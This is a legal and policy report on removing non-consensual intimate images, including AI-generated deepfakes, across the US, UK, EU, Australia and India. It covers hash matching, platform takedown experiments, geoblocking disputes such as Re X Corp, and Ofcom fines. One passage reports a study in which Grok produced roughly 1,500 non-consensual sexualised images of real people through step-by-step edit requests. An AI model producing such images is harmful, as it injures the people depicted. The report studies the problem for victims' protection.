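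The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to search engines and services where users share content with each other, if they have "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users or if the UK is one of its target markets. It also has them if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. The last test is useful against a small foreign forum that has few UK members but hosts pictures of British women.

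Since March 2025, these services have had to take down illegal content swiftly once they learn of it, through a report or otherwise. They must also use proportionate systems to keep users from encountering certain kinds of illegal content, and Parliament has included the sharing of intimate images among them. A provider judging whether a post is illegal must disregard whether anything connected with it happened in the United Kingdom. The American platform therefore cannot refuse to act on the ground that the creator was in Dublin, although the duty applies only to the service as people in the United Kingdom use it.

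"Swiftly" is not defined as a fixed period. In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a 48-hour rule similar to the American one. Parliament had not enacted it by May, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* (2026), an article for compliance professionals.

On 18 May 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, decided to recommend in its codes of practice that certain services use hash matching to detect copies of intimate images, including synthetic ones. ComplexDiscovery reported that the revised codes would take effect in the autumn if Parliament did not object. On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put the measures in place. The codes are not strictly binding. A company can comply with the Act in other ways, but it has to show that its methods are good enough, and Ofcom can fine it if they are not.

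### The European Union, Australia and India

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies have their headquarters. The company must have a "substantial connection" to the EU, which can be an office there, a significant number of users relative to a member state's population, or activities aimed at a member state. Signs that a company is targeting a member state include using the local currency or language, or advertising there. A website that people in the EU can open does not create a substantial connection on that basis alone.

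Every host must let "any individual or entity" report illegal content electronically, so the woman in Manchester can do so even though she lives outside the EU. She can point out that posting the image is a crime in Ireland. The host must deal with her notice in a timely and careful way. If it is clear from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the image is illegal, the host is treated as knowing about it and can lose its protection from liability if it leaves the image up.

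National authorities can also order a host to act, and the host must tell them what it did. The Digital Services Act sets out what such an order must contain, but the power to issue one comes from other laws. The directive on violence against women will require every member state to have measures for prompt removal, including binding orders to hosts. A company without an EU office must appoint a legal representative in a member state where it offers services, which gives the authorities someone to contact if the company complies.

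In Australia, the victim complains to the regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, who can order a social network, messaging service, website or hosting company to remove the image within 24 hours. The Commissioner can act for a woman in Sydney against a forum that has no other connection with Australia, but the woman in Manchester could use this route only if the poster lived in Australia.

India has the shortest deadline. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had two hours, down from 24, to act on a complaint about an image that shows someone nude or in a sexual act, including "artificially morphed" pictures. They have three hours, down from 36, to obey a court or government order to remove unlawful content. A platform that misses these deadlines can lose its immunity for what its users post. India's information technology law applies to violations committed abroad if they involve a computer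 or network in India. Platforms with more than five million registered users there must also appoint compliance staff who live in the country. India can put much less pressure on a small foreign forum that has no staff or money there.

A two-hour deadline barely gives one person time to read a complaint, look at the image and check anything that seems odd, and the complaint may arrive in the middle of the night. A company that takes the deadline seriously will probably remove the image before checking the complaint.

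### Private messages, own content and search engines

Indicator notes that many synthetic intimate images circulate in private groups as disappearing messages, which victims cannot access. The FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms, but the duty to remove images applies to "published" ones, which may not include a message to one friend. If the service uses end-to-end encryption, the company cannot see the image unless someone in the conversation reports it.

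British law has a similar gap for private messages. The Online Safety Act covers most messaging apps, but not email or ordinary text messages, and Parliament barred Ofcom from recommending in its codes that services scan private messages. The EU's rules for online platforms generally exclude private messaging. Australia's regulator can send removal notices to messaging and email services, but only after someone tells it about the image.

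The rules also have gaps for sites that choose and post their own content. The American removal duty does not apply to these sites unless non-consensual intimate images are part of their regular business. The FTC has relied on this exception in warning letters about nudification services. The exception should also cover a site devoted to sexual deepfakes of celebrities, even if the owner uploads every video, but probably not a general pornography site that buys one such video from a studio. In Britain, pornography sites that publish only their own material mainly have to check their visitors' ages. In the EU, such a site does not count as a host of other people's content, but the company that rents it server space does and has to accept notices. Australia can send removal notices to ordinary websites, regardless of who created the content.

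A search engine does not mainly provide a forum for its users' posts, so Google Search is probably not a covered platform in the United States. Indicator found that Google still lets people request the removal of results that falsely show them nude or in a sexual act. The Online Safety Act covers search engines and requires them to minimise the risk of people finding illegal content. Under data protection law in Britain and the EU, the woman can also ask a search engine to remove results from searches for her name. The page would stay online, but her employer would be less likely to come across it.

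### How hash matching finds copies

A victim who has reported one post may find the same picture elsewhere the next day. StopNCII.org, a free service run by Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline, tries to prevent this without asking her to send the picture to anyone. It works like this, according to consumer advice from the FTC:

1. She opens a case on the website and selects the image on her own phone or computer.
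2. The software computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash. The image itself stays on her device.
3. StopNCII sends the hash to the platforms that take part.
4. Those platforms look for matching images and block them.

The type of hash determines which copies of an image a platform can find. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact duplicates of a file. For photographs, StopNCII uses a perceptual hash called PDQ, which describes the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 binary digits. Saving the picture at a smaller size might change a handful of these digits, while two unrelated pictures would differ in about 128. The platform counts the digits that differ between two hashes, and a common rule is to treat 31 or fewer as a match.

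Even perceptual hashes can miss a picture that someone has cropped, mirrored or covered with stickers. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the method a partial solution because users can easily upload edited versions. It also works only on platforms that take part, and it requires a copy of the image, so a victim who has only heard from a colleague that a picture exists cannot use it.

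Synthetic images make the problem worse, because anyone who still has the source photograph can generate a new nude with a different pose, background and lighting. People would recognise the same woman, but the new image would have a different hash. Hashing the source photograph, such as a graduation portrait, would not help, because the nude looks too different to match it and most matches would be innocent copies of the photograph.

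Grok users routinely asked for this sort of variation in early 2026. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March for *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They used an AI model and human reviewers to examine some 50,000 in which Grok had produced an image. About 3% of those, or roughly 1,500, ended in a non-consensual sexualised image of a real person.

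The requests often came as a series of small edits. In these conversations, 60.4% of requests were for something more revealing, 28.4% for a different costume and 20.2% for a new pose or angle, with many in more than one category. Fontana and colleagues did not test whether hashes would match the edited images. A small change to the clothing might leave most of the hash intact, but a new pose very probably would not. The American removal duty may also not cover many of the pictures, because a revealing costume is not nudity.

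The law has the same limit as the technology because it only requires a platform that has removed an image to look for "identical" copies. A regenerated image is not identical to the one removed, so the victim has to find it and send a new request. Searching for the victim's face instead would catch many regenerated images, but platforms would have to scan the faces of everyone who appears on the service, and the search would also flag ordinary photographs of her, such as holiday pictures.

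### How platforms respond in practice

The best experiment on removal predates the American deadline. Li, Zhang and colleagues used AI to make 50 realistic nudes of people who do not exist, and posted them on X from ten accounts. Posing as the people shown, they reported half of the images under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and the other half as copyright infringements, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

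| Type of report | Images | Removed | Time taken | Consequence for the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours | Temporary suspension of all five |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | None removed in three weeks | None |

American copyright law already required platforms to respond promptly to valid notices, whereas X's nudity policy was only a promise. In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, Li told Hindi (2026) that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". That is a fair reading of the result, but the experiment covered a small number of images on one platform, X, in 2024, before the TAKE IT DOWN Act existed.

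Copyright was never a good substitute for a removal law. Copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it. The woman in Manchester might have a claim if the creator had altered a selfie, but the photographer probably owns the copyright in her graduation portrait. A takedown notice would also have to include her full name and address, which she may not want to give to a website that hosts stolen pictures.

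Legal pressure also does not work everywhere. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied copyright notices about intimate images across the web in *A Law of One's Own* and found that hosts removed only 4% of the reported addresses within 48 hours. Most complaints about non-commercial images concerned smaller websites. The difference from X's perfect record suggests that the law works on companies with something to lose. A 48-hour rule will therefore probably work on large platforms but fail on many of the sites where the images end up.

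Since May 2026, researchers have published more about reporting forms than about image removals. Indicator checked 16 large apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, it had found a way to report synthetic intimate images on all except Apple. Some reporting options were awkward to use. Bluesky, for instance, put its option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account. X had added a button for reports under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A form shows that a company has prepared for complaints, but not how it handles them.

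Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 experiment since the law took effect. Repeating it would be fairly easy, and sending half of the reports from Britain would show whether platforms treat foreign victims differently. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that all the major platforms had set up a process, but that advocates could not see how they decided what to remove. Fontana and colleagues also mention a 2026 study of three forums used for making these images, which found that a new American regulation had not reduced image-making there. This finding doesn't show whether platforms remove pictures on request, but it is a poor sign for anyone hoping that removal rules will discourage creators.

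Victims describe reporting as exhausting. Li, Kennon and colleagues (2025), in *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, interviewed 13 people who had reported intimate images online and concluded that the reporting systems were hostile, opaque and ineffective. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are, but they help explain why a deadline alone may achieve less than hoped, since it starts only after the victim has found the image and worked out how to report it. Li told Hindi that the new law still leaves survivors to search for images of their own abuse and to start again each time the images reappear.

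### False and abusive requests

A system that removes pictures quickly for victims can also remove them in response to false reports. A performer might report a rival's lawful nude, or a politician might report an embarrassing picture. In a 2025 speech to Congress, President Trump said of the Take It Down Act, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", complaining that nobody gets treated worse online than he does.

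The penalties encourage platforms to grant every removal request. A company that wrongly leaves an image up risks a $53,088 penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is immune. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* that no lawyer would advise a platform to take that risk for a single post. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result is a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who have consented to their own pictures, and political speech that the administration dislikes. She also expects the FTC to be more lenient with companies close to the government.

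Supporters can point to some safeguards. The person making the request must sign it and state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual. Only the person in the image or her representative can make a request, so a stranger who disapproves of nudity cannot. The FTC can penalise a platform only for failing to "reasonably comply", which should protect one that checks a request and rejects it as obviously false. The immunity also applies only when facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication apparent.

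These safeguards do little for a poster whose picture has been removed. American copyright law makes people liable for knowingly false notices and lets the poster contest a removal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no process for counter-notices or for restoring content. The Act's removal section also sets no penalty for lying in a notice. The FTC's guide advises platforms to tell the complainant what they decided but does not mention telling the poster. In the EU, by contrast, a host must normally give the poster its reasons for a removal. All but the smallest platforms must also hear appeals and suspend people who frequently send baseless notices.

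The worry about over-removal rests mainly on these incentives and on experience with copyright notices. Nobody has yet measured how many lawful pictures platforms have removed because of the new rules. Tech Policy Press argues that companies should disclose more about how they handle complaints and use the data to make fewer mistakes. More disclosure would help show whether the worry is justified, without harming victims.

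Copying the whole copyright procedure would be a mistake. Under it, a platform that receives a valid counter-notice generally has to restore the material within 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. A creator in Dublin could then force the woman in Manchester to start an American lawsuit to keep her own fake nude offline. An EU-style appeal, in which the picture stays down until a person has reviewed it, would protect wrongly accused posters without giving the creator that power.

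## Hiding an image in one country or deleting it everywhere

After the woman in Manchester reports her picture to the American platform, she can no longer see it on her phone. The platform may have deleted the post, or it may have hidden it only from people in the United Kingdom, in which case her cousin in Toronto can still open it.

Geoblocking means hiding content from users who appear to be in one country while leaving it visible elsewhere. The platform estimates each visitor's country by looking up their IP address in a database. Worldwide removal means that nobody can see the content, usually because the platform has deleted it. De-indexing means that a search engine stops listing a page in its results, either for everyone or for users in some countries.

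Removal laws often leave it unclear whether geoblocking is enough. The most direct test so far on an intimate image comes from British Columbia.

### X and an altered picture in British Columbia

In an early decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles certain disputes online, made an "avowed anti-trans activist" pay a transgender woman C$7,500 for sharing a picture of her head on a masculine body. The tribunal described the picture as "relatively benign" out of context, according to the Canadian news channel CP24. The harm came from the way the activist had shared it.

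In March 2025 Eric Regehr, the tribunal's vice chair, made a further order under the province's Intimate Images Protection Act, requiring internet companies to remove the image from their platforms, delete it and take it out of search results. The woman, identified in the decisions as TR, had to send the order to X herself. By 14 April X had received it and blocked access throughout Canada to a post containing the image. X cannot block a post in only one province, so even this limited response applied British Columbia's law to the rest of the country. X did the same with more posts that TR reported over the next two months, many apparently from one persistent account.

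TR asked the Civil Resolution Tribunal to penalise X for hiding the image in Canada instead of deleting it. X replied that it had complied, because a province has no authority over what people see elsewhere. In *Re X Corp* (2025), Regehr disagreed because he had ordered X to remove the image.

The Act allows a penalty of up to C$5,000 a day for an organisation, capped at C$100,000 per order. Regehr counted 92 days, stopping on 16 July, when X formally disputed the claim. Over that period, about a fifth of the maximum daily penalty was enough to reach the cap, and he imposed the full C$100,000. The penalty was payable to the province, not to TR.

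Regehr accepted that the block had probably reduced the number of people who saw the image, but he called geofencing, X's word for geoblocking, "really not a solution at all". Part of the harm is knowing that people might see the picture, and most of the world still could. People in Canada could also legally get round the block with a VPN. He thought X had chosen not to comply, since the order was clear and X already deletes posts that break its own rules.

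Regehr could not rule on whether the order was constitutional, because the tribunal has no authority to consider constitutional arguments. Canada's constitution gives provinces power over "property and civil rights" within their borders, and X relied on two Supreme Court cases about provincial laws that affected rights elsewhere. Regehr had to presume that the Act was valid and that he could make an order with global effect.

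The decision was also a weak precedent because neither side had argued the law well. X made very brief submissions and ignored several invitations to add to them. TR represented herself and drafted her reply with AI. The reply quoted a nonexistent paragraph 150 from a judgment with 124 paragraphs.

### A court challenge and a second decision

In November 2025 X asked the British Columbia Supreme Court to quash the penalty, arguing that a "global blocking order" would undermine other countries' sovereignty and threaten free speech, The Canadian Press reported. TR called the petition an abuse of process. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she would join the case to defend the Act. "Blocking access only within our borders is not enough," she said in a provincial government statement.

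A year later the court had still not published a decision, but TR had lost a second case before the tribunal. She had asked for another C$100,000 because the image was still on X. *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) describes Regehr's decision of 2 November 2026. This time X had filed much more evidence, including a legal expert's opinion that the image would not be illegal in the United States. Regehr said it was unfortunate that X had not presented its full case the first time, but he did not treat his earlier conclusions as binding.

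He found that X had still not complied with the strict terms of the order. But he also found that it had made "every reasonable effort" by geoblocking the image, so he refused the penalty. His main reason was comity, courts' respect for other countries' authority, which can limit how broadly they interpret a law's reach abroad. He also rejected X's request that TR pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000, partly because such an order could discourage other victims.

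The Canadian Press reported in November 2026 that Regehr was reversing the original fine. Steacy's fuller account says that Regehr refused to impose an additional fine, which fits better because X's petition against the first was still pending. For now, TR has an order to delete the image, but X can apparently disobey it without further penalty as long as it keeps blocking the posts she finds.

The constitutional question remains open, although a 2026 ruling by the province's Court of Appeal may help TR's side. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photographs of faces from public websites and sells facial recognition to police forces. The court upheld an order requiring Clearview to make its best efforts to delete images of people in British Columbia that it had collected without their consent. Osler's *Application of privacy legislation to foreign corporations* (2026) explains that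 the province's privacy law could apply because Clearview's business had a "real and substantial connection" with the province, even after it stopped marketing there. The court gave the physical location of servers and users much less weight than older cases had.

X also has users in British Columbia, and TR lives there. But Clearview collected the pictures for its own product, whereas X shows readers around the world posts that other people have made. The Supreme Court could accept that the Act applies to X and still find that an order to delete a post everywhere goes too far.

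### The tests that other courts have used

The Supreme Court of Canada had already approved a worldwide order in a commercial dispute, *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017). Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling Equustek's product and using its trade secrets to make a rival one. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling worldwide from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from search results, but only on google.ca, and Datalink moved its goods to new pages. The court upheld, by seven votes to two, an order for Google to de-index Datalink's websites worldwide until the trial.

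The majority applied the usual test for a temporary injunction, which asks whether there is a serious issue to be tried, whether the applicant, here Equustek, would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and whether the balance of convenience favours the order. They held that a court with authority over a company can control its conduct anywhere in the world if this is necessary to make the injunction effective. A worldwide order was necessary here because most of Datalink's sales took place outside Canada. They called Google's objection about comity "theoretical" because Google had no evidence that obeying would break another country's law and could ask the court to change the order if it found such evidence. The two dissenting judges thought the court should have declined to make the order, partly because it was temporary in form but in effect ended the case.

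Google asked for a change to the order after a court in California barred its enforcement in the United States. The British Columbia court refused in 2018 because American law did not prohibit Google from de-indexing the sites. In *Re X Corp*, Regehr declined to rely on *Equustek* because the injunction against Google came from a court's general power to do what is just between the parties, while his own power came entirely from a provincial statute.

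The EU Court of Justice gave two judgments on the subject within nine days in 2019. *Google v CNIL* arose after the French data protection authority fined Google €100,000 for removing search results about people only from its European sites. The court held that EU law does not require worldwide de-indexing. A search engine must de-index the results in all the member states, and must prevent or at least seriously discourage people in the EU from finding them through its other versions. The judges noted that countries balance privacy and access to information differently, but left national authorities free to order worldwide de-indexing after weighing those interests under their own standards.

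*Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* was about removing the post itself. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a "corrupt oaf" and a "lousy traitor". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing the post, and Facebook blocked it in Austria. The EU court held that the EU's e-commerce directive did not prevent a national court from ordering removal worldwide, provided that the order respected international law, but it did not explain what international law allows. It also held that a national court could order the removal of equivalent posts if the host could find them without making a fresh judgement about each. This would presumably include the same nude image with a new caption, but perhaps not a newly generated one in a different pose.

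Since the Digital Services Act, an order to a host must reach no further than is strictly necessary to achieve its objective. According to the Act's recitals, an order should normally apply only in the country that issues it, unless the content breaks EU law itself or the rights at stake require a wider scope.

The Australian case began in April 2024, when a man stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in a Sydney church and an eleven-second video of the attack spread online. The eSafety Commissioner told X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing the video. Meta and Reddit deleted the posts the Commissioner had identified on their platforms, according to the Commissioner's *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*, but X blocked the 65 posts only for users in Australia. The Commissioner wanted an injunction requiring X to hide them from all users worldwide.

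In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Geoffrey Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia refused to extend a temporary order requiring X Corp to hide material from users worldwide. Australia's Online Safety Act defines removal as making material inaccessible to users in Australia. Kennett held that these users include people in Australia who use a VPN, so geoblocking did not fully achieve the Act's aim. But the company only had to take reasonable steps, and he considered what it was reasonable for Australia to require, given the other interests affected. He decided that a worldwide ban would in effect let an Australian official choose what people in every other country could see, and that Parliament would have had to grant that power in clear words.

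Kennett added that courts should hesitate to make orders they cannot enforce, and both sides' experts agreed that an American court would not enforce this one. The regulator later dropped the court case and left the notice for a tribunal to review, according to iTnews' *eSafety drops Federal Court action against X*, so the ruling remains provisional. Regehr seems to have relied on it in his second decision. The Canadian Press quotes his description of a court's conclusion that such an order would "govern a foreign corporation's operations in a foreign country", which closely matches Kennett's reasoning.

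| Decision | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Equustek*, Canada, 2017 | Is a worldwide order necessary to prevent irreparable harm, and does the balance of convenience favour it? | Worldwide de-indexing |
| *Google v CNIL*, EU, 2019 | Does EU law require worldwide de-indexing? | No, but national authorities may order it |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, EU, 2019 | Does EU law prevent a court from ordering worldwide removal? | No, if the order respects international law |
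| *eSafety v X*, Australia, 2024 | Is worldwide removal a step that it is reasonable to require, given comity? | No; geoblocking stayed in place |
| *Re X Corp*, British Columbia, 2025 | Did X do what the order told it to do? | No; C$100,000 penalty |
| Second decision on X, British Columbia, 2026 | Did X make every reasonable effort, given comity? | Yes; no further penalty |

The Canadian judges in *Equustek* first considered what the injured company needed, and would hold back because of other countries' interests only if someone could prove a conflict. Kennett started with those interests, which would make it much harder for a victim to win. In the second British Columbia case, X also submitted evidence of American law, which Google had not done in *Equustek*.

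### The argument for worldwide removal

Supporters of worldwide removal could put their case like this:

1. The harm to the victim continues wherever people can see the image.
2. People can easily get round a block that covers one country.
3. No country has an interest in keeping the image online.
4. A platform that has to remove the image should therefore remove it everywhere.

The first premise is largely true, because most people in Peru will never see the Manchester woman's picture and would not recognise her if they did. But she may have relatives, former classmates or a future employer abroad, and she cannot know which of them will come across it. Someone abroad can also save the picture and repost it, and the block may not cover the new post.

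The second premise is true of anyone determined to see the picture. TR told CTV News that a viewer in Canada only has to switch to a British or American server, and Kennett accepted that a significant number of Australians use VPNs. However, a colleague who might have stumbled on the post won't switch servers to look for something she doesn't know exists. The block therefore works fairly well against accidental viewing, unless the colleague already has a VPN running for another reason. It does little against a harasser who sends the link to the victim's friends and tells them how to open it.

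The third premise is the weakest, because definitions of an intimate image are broad enough to cover some pictures that another country may have good reason to protect.

In July 2025 the American satirical cartoon series *South Park* ended an episode with a realistic AI-made film of President Trump walking naked through a desert. The film may well fit the definition of an intimate image in English law, and he presumably did not consent to it. An English order to delete it worldwide would also stop Americans from watching satire of their own president.

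News reports are less of a problem. A newspaper investigating a nudification site might print a blurred example, which could still count as intimate in England if the blurring covered no more than underwear would. Another country might consider the report lawful and useful. But a journalist can usually describe the picture instead. In *AQ v. BW* (2025), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case about a real photograph, Regehr similarly said that no message in the public interest would have needed to include the image. The person who posted it had claimed to be protecting a child and educating people about sexually transmitted infections, but the accompanying text suggested that anyone who received the photograph would vomit.

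Disputed consent is harder for a platform to judge. The poster in *AQ v. BW* also said that the woman had put the photograph online publicly and so agreed to others sharing it. Regehr found that she had shared it privately with one person, which gave nobody else permission. He decided this after several rounds of written argument, and a platform that must act within 48 hours has no time for that. The legal requirements for consent also vary from place to place. An actress might have agreed aloud to a synthetic nude scene, which could be enough in England but not in Texas. If she later denied having agreed, a worldwide order based on the Texan rule would also delete the scene in places where her agreement was valid.

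TR's own picture is a difficult case too. The activist used it in a political quarrel about gender, and X's expert thought it lawful in the United States. That gives an American court more reason to object than it would have with an ordinary synthetic nude, though the picture is no less cruel to her.

The third premise is much more convincing if it covers only realistic sexual images of private people who plainly did not agree to them. Some countries have not yet made it a crime to share such images, but it is hard to think of one with a real interest in keeping them online. A court could reasonably order their removal worldwide, as long as the poster has a chance to contest the order and the platform has a chance to show that obeying it would break another country's law. The order would still be hard to enforce if the host's country refused to help.

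A company can still delete an image voluntarily. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* separates whether a provincial tribunal should have power over the whole world from whether X should take the picture down. In the Australian case, comity was a reason not to force X to delete the stabbing video, but it gave X no reason to keep it. Kennett found no dispute that X could have deleted the video without breaking American law.

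### Would repressive governments claim the same power?

X warned in its petition to the British Columbia court that if every country could issue worldwide orders, the internet would show only what "the most restrictive country in the world" allowed. A hostile government could, for instance, demand the removal of statements by a Canadian prime minister.

Courts have already issued worldwide removal orders for other kinds of content. In 2019 the Delhi High Court told Facebook, Google and Twitter to remove videos it considered defamatory of Baba Ramdev, a yoga teacher and prominent businessman. The order applied worldwide to videos uploaded from India, and only within India to those uploaded from elsewhere. Although India is a democracy and the judge was applying ordinary defamation law, people in other countries lost access to criticism of a powerful man.

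Repressive governments already order platforms to delete criticism, and they do not need a Canadian precedent to do so. Whether a platform obeys depends mostly on whether it has staff, income or users to lose in that country. But a platform that wants to refuse can currently say that it deletes nothing worldwide on the orders of a single country, which would be harder to say after obeying such an order from British Columbia.

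A better approach is to allow worldwide orders only for some kinds of content. Many countries now forbid publishing a realistic sexual fake of a private person, while a statement by a prime minister is lawful in most countries. Judges already compare foreign laws when they decide whether to extradite someone, and they could do the same before ordering a platform to delete content worldwide. If the content is lawful where the platform is based or where most of its readers live, the order should apply only in the country that issued it.

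Even with this limit, a minister who appears in a genuine but embarrassing video could claim it was fake and ask for its deletion everywhere. The rule would therefore need an exception for matters of public concern and an independent judge or tribunal to apply it. Countries whose governments worry X's lawyers tend to lack such judges and tribunals.

### The Manchester picture on the American platform

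The woman in Manchester can avoid most of this dispute because the platform is American, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires it to "remove" the image after a valid request. It would be hard to read "remove" as allowing the platform to hide the picture only from Americans. The company would be deleting the post under American law, so no foreign authority would be imposing anything on it. The Manchester picture should meet the Act's definition because it is a realistic nude. TR may not have this option, because a tribunal called the image in that case relatively benign, and it may not show enough to meet the definition.

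She would probably get a narrower remedy under British law. The platform's duties under the Online Safety Act apply to the service as people in the United Kingdom use it, so the platform could comply by geoblocking the post there, and her cousin could still see it.

A court following *Equustek* could go further if it had authority over the platform. The woman is suffering harm that money would not repair, deleting one post takes almost no effort, and the platform could hardly argue that American law forbids the deletion, since American law also requires it. Kennett's test would be harder for her to meet. She could not distinguish her case just by pointing out that she lives in the country making the order, because the bishop lived in Australia. She could argue that the stabbing was a public event of interest to people abroad, and that nobody has a comparable interest in a fake nude of her.

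An Irish court could also make an order, because the creator posted the image from Dublin. An order covering only Ireland would hide the image from people who have probably never met her but leave it visible to her colleagues in Manchester, which is a strong reason for a wider order under the Digital Services Act. But the Act allows only what is strictly necessary, so the platform might argue that blocking the post in Ireland and the United Kingdom is enough.

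De-indexing would help with the copy on the forum, whose operators may never respond to a removal request. The United Kingdom has had its own version of EU data protection law since Brexit, so the woman would ask Google to hide the page from people in Britain who search for her name. If *Google v CNIL* is still a guide to the British rule, Google would not have to hide the page in Canada, where her cousin could still find it by searching for her name.

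## What regulators can do when a foreign provider ignores them

The operator of the forum that holds a copy of the Manchester picture may never answer a removal request. In Britain, Ofcom is then responsible for enforcing the Online Safety Act against the forum. This section lists Ofcom's measures from mildest to most severe, along with who has to cooperate for each to work.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Where they are |
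|---|---|---|
| Information demand | The provider, or another firm that has the information | Wherever they do business |
| Fine or daily penalty | The provider | Wherever it is based |
| Debt recovery, with UK assets | A court and bailiffs | United Kingdom |
| Debt recovery, without UK assets | A foreign court, and often investigators who can find the owners | Wherever the assets are |
| Order to cut off payments or advertising | A UK court, then the firms that supply the site | United Kingdom, and abroad if the supplier has no British business |
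| Order to block access | A UK court, then internet providers or app stores | Mostly the United Kingdom |

### Information demands

Ofcom can order a company to answer questions by a set deadline. It said in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had sent 197 of these notices to businesses with American addresses by 26 February 2026, none of them through mutual legal assistance. Writing directly to a company is much faster, but no American official backs the notice if the company ignores it.

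The largest platforms have too much business in Britain to ignore Ofcom, so they challenge it in court instead. In February, Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on content moderation, including how many users had seen harmful content (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog*, 2026). The companies argued, among other things, that Ofcom had exceeded its powers and had made up its mind in advance. The High Court rejected the whole challenge (Administrative Court Blog, *Information notices under the Online Safety Act*, 2026).

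Ofcom can also inspect a company's premises and interview its staff, according to *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*, a guide by the law firm Bristows. These powers are of little use if the company has no premises or staff in Britain.

Ignoring an information demand can also be a crime. The law firm Katten warns that people who run services abroad could be arrested when they travel to the UK. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Crime and Policing Act adds personal criminal liability for failing to comply with an Ofcom decision about intimate images. The threat is much stronger against someone who might visit the country, as with Anthony Rotondo in Australia.

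### Ofcom's fines and who has paid them

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By 6 October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers under the Online Safety Act, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee.

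| Provider | Apparent location | Breach | Total fine | Response | Paid by 6 October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech (Undress.cc, a nudification site) | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £55,000 | Blocked UK visitors | Possibly |
| AVS Group (at least 18 sites) | Belize address | Age checks; information request | £1,050,000 | Missed the payment deadline | No |
| 8579 LLC | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £1,400,000 | One site still in breach at the decision | No |
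| Kick Online (motherless.com) | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £830,000 | Added age checks | No |
| 4chan | United States | Age checks; risk assessment; terms of service | £520,000 | No changes by June 2026 | No |
| Youngtek (four sites) | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £600,000 | Added age checks | No |
| Provider of fapello.com | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £630,000 | Blocked UK visitors | No |
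| Provider of xgroovy.com | Not announced | Age checks; information request | £730,000 | Added age checks, then blocked UK visitors | No |

The totals exclude daily penalties. Ofcom generally refuses to say which companies have paid, so most of the last column is inferred. Two companies paid £135,000 between them, so no company fined more than that can have paid in full. The provider of xgroovy.com may still have had time to pay, because Ofcom (2026) fined it only on 4 September and must allow at least 28 days.

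A provider's location is hard to establish. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom Fines Adult Website Provider £1 Million* (2025) describes AVS as registered in the UK, but mentions a BBC report linking its sites to an address in Belize that many companies use without having an office there. The BBC asked whether AVS knew about the fine. Ofcom, answering another *Freedom of Information request* (2026) in August, counted nine fined companies that were based abroad or did not state where they were based.

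Nearly all these fines are about keeping children away from pornography. Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech because children could open Undress.cc, and the decision did not concern the women whose photographs people altered there. The table is therefore good evidence of how overseas providers react to a British regulator, but very little evidence of how well Ofcom enforces the duties on intimate images. In September, Ofcom was still telling companies to prepare for its new measures on those images. Its investigation of X over Grok does concern intimate images directly.

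Ofcom's director of enforcement, Suzanne Cater, told LBC that the regulator judges itself by how companies behave, not by how much money it recovers. The table gives this approach some support, since five of the eight providers added age checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom (2026) reported, for example, that Youngtek had put age checks on all the sites under investigation. But a pornography site can check ages and carry on trading, while a site devoted to sexual fakes of real women would have to give up most of its content to comply, so it has much less reason to cooperate.

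### Daily penalties

If a company does not fix a breach, Ofcom can add a penalty for each day of delay. AVS faced £1,000 a day over its age checks and £300 a day, for up to 60 days, over the unanswered information request. By March 2026 it owed £8,000 in daily penalties for the age checks and £18,000 for the information request, according to MLex's *Porn company AVS fails to pay UK online safety fine* (2026). The £18,000 covers the full 60 days, so AVS apparently never answered the request. The £8,000 covers only eight days, which suggests that AVS fixed its age checks fairly quickly, though it did not pay what it owed.

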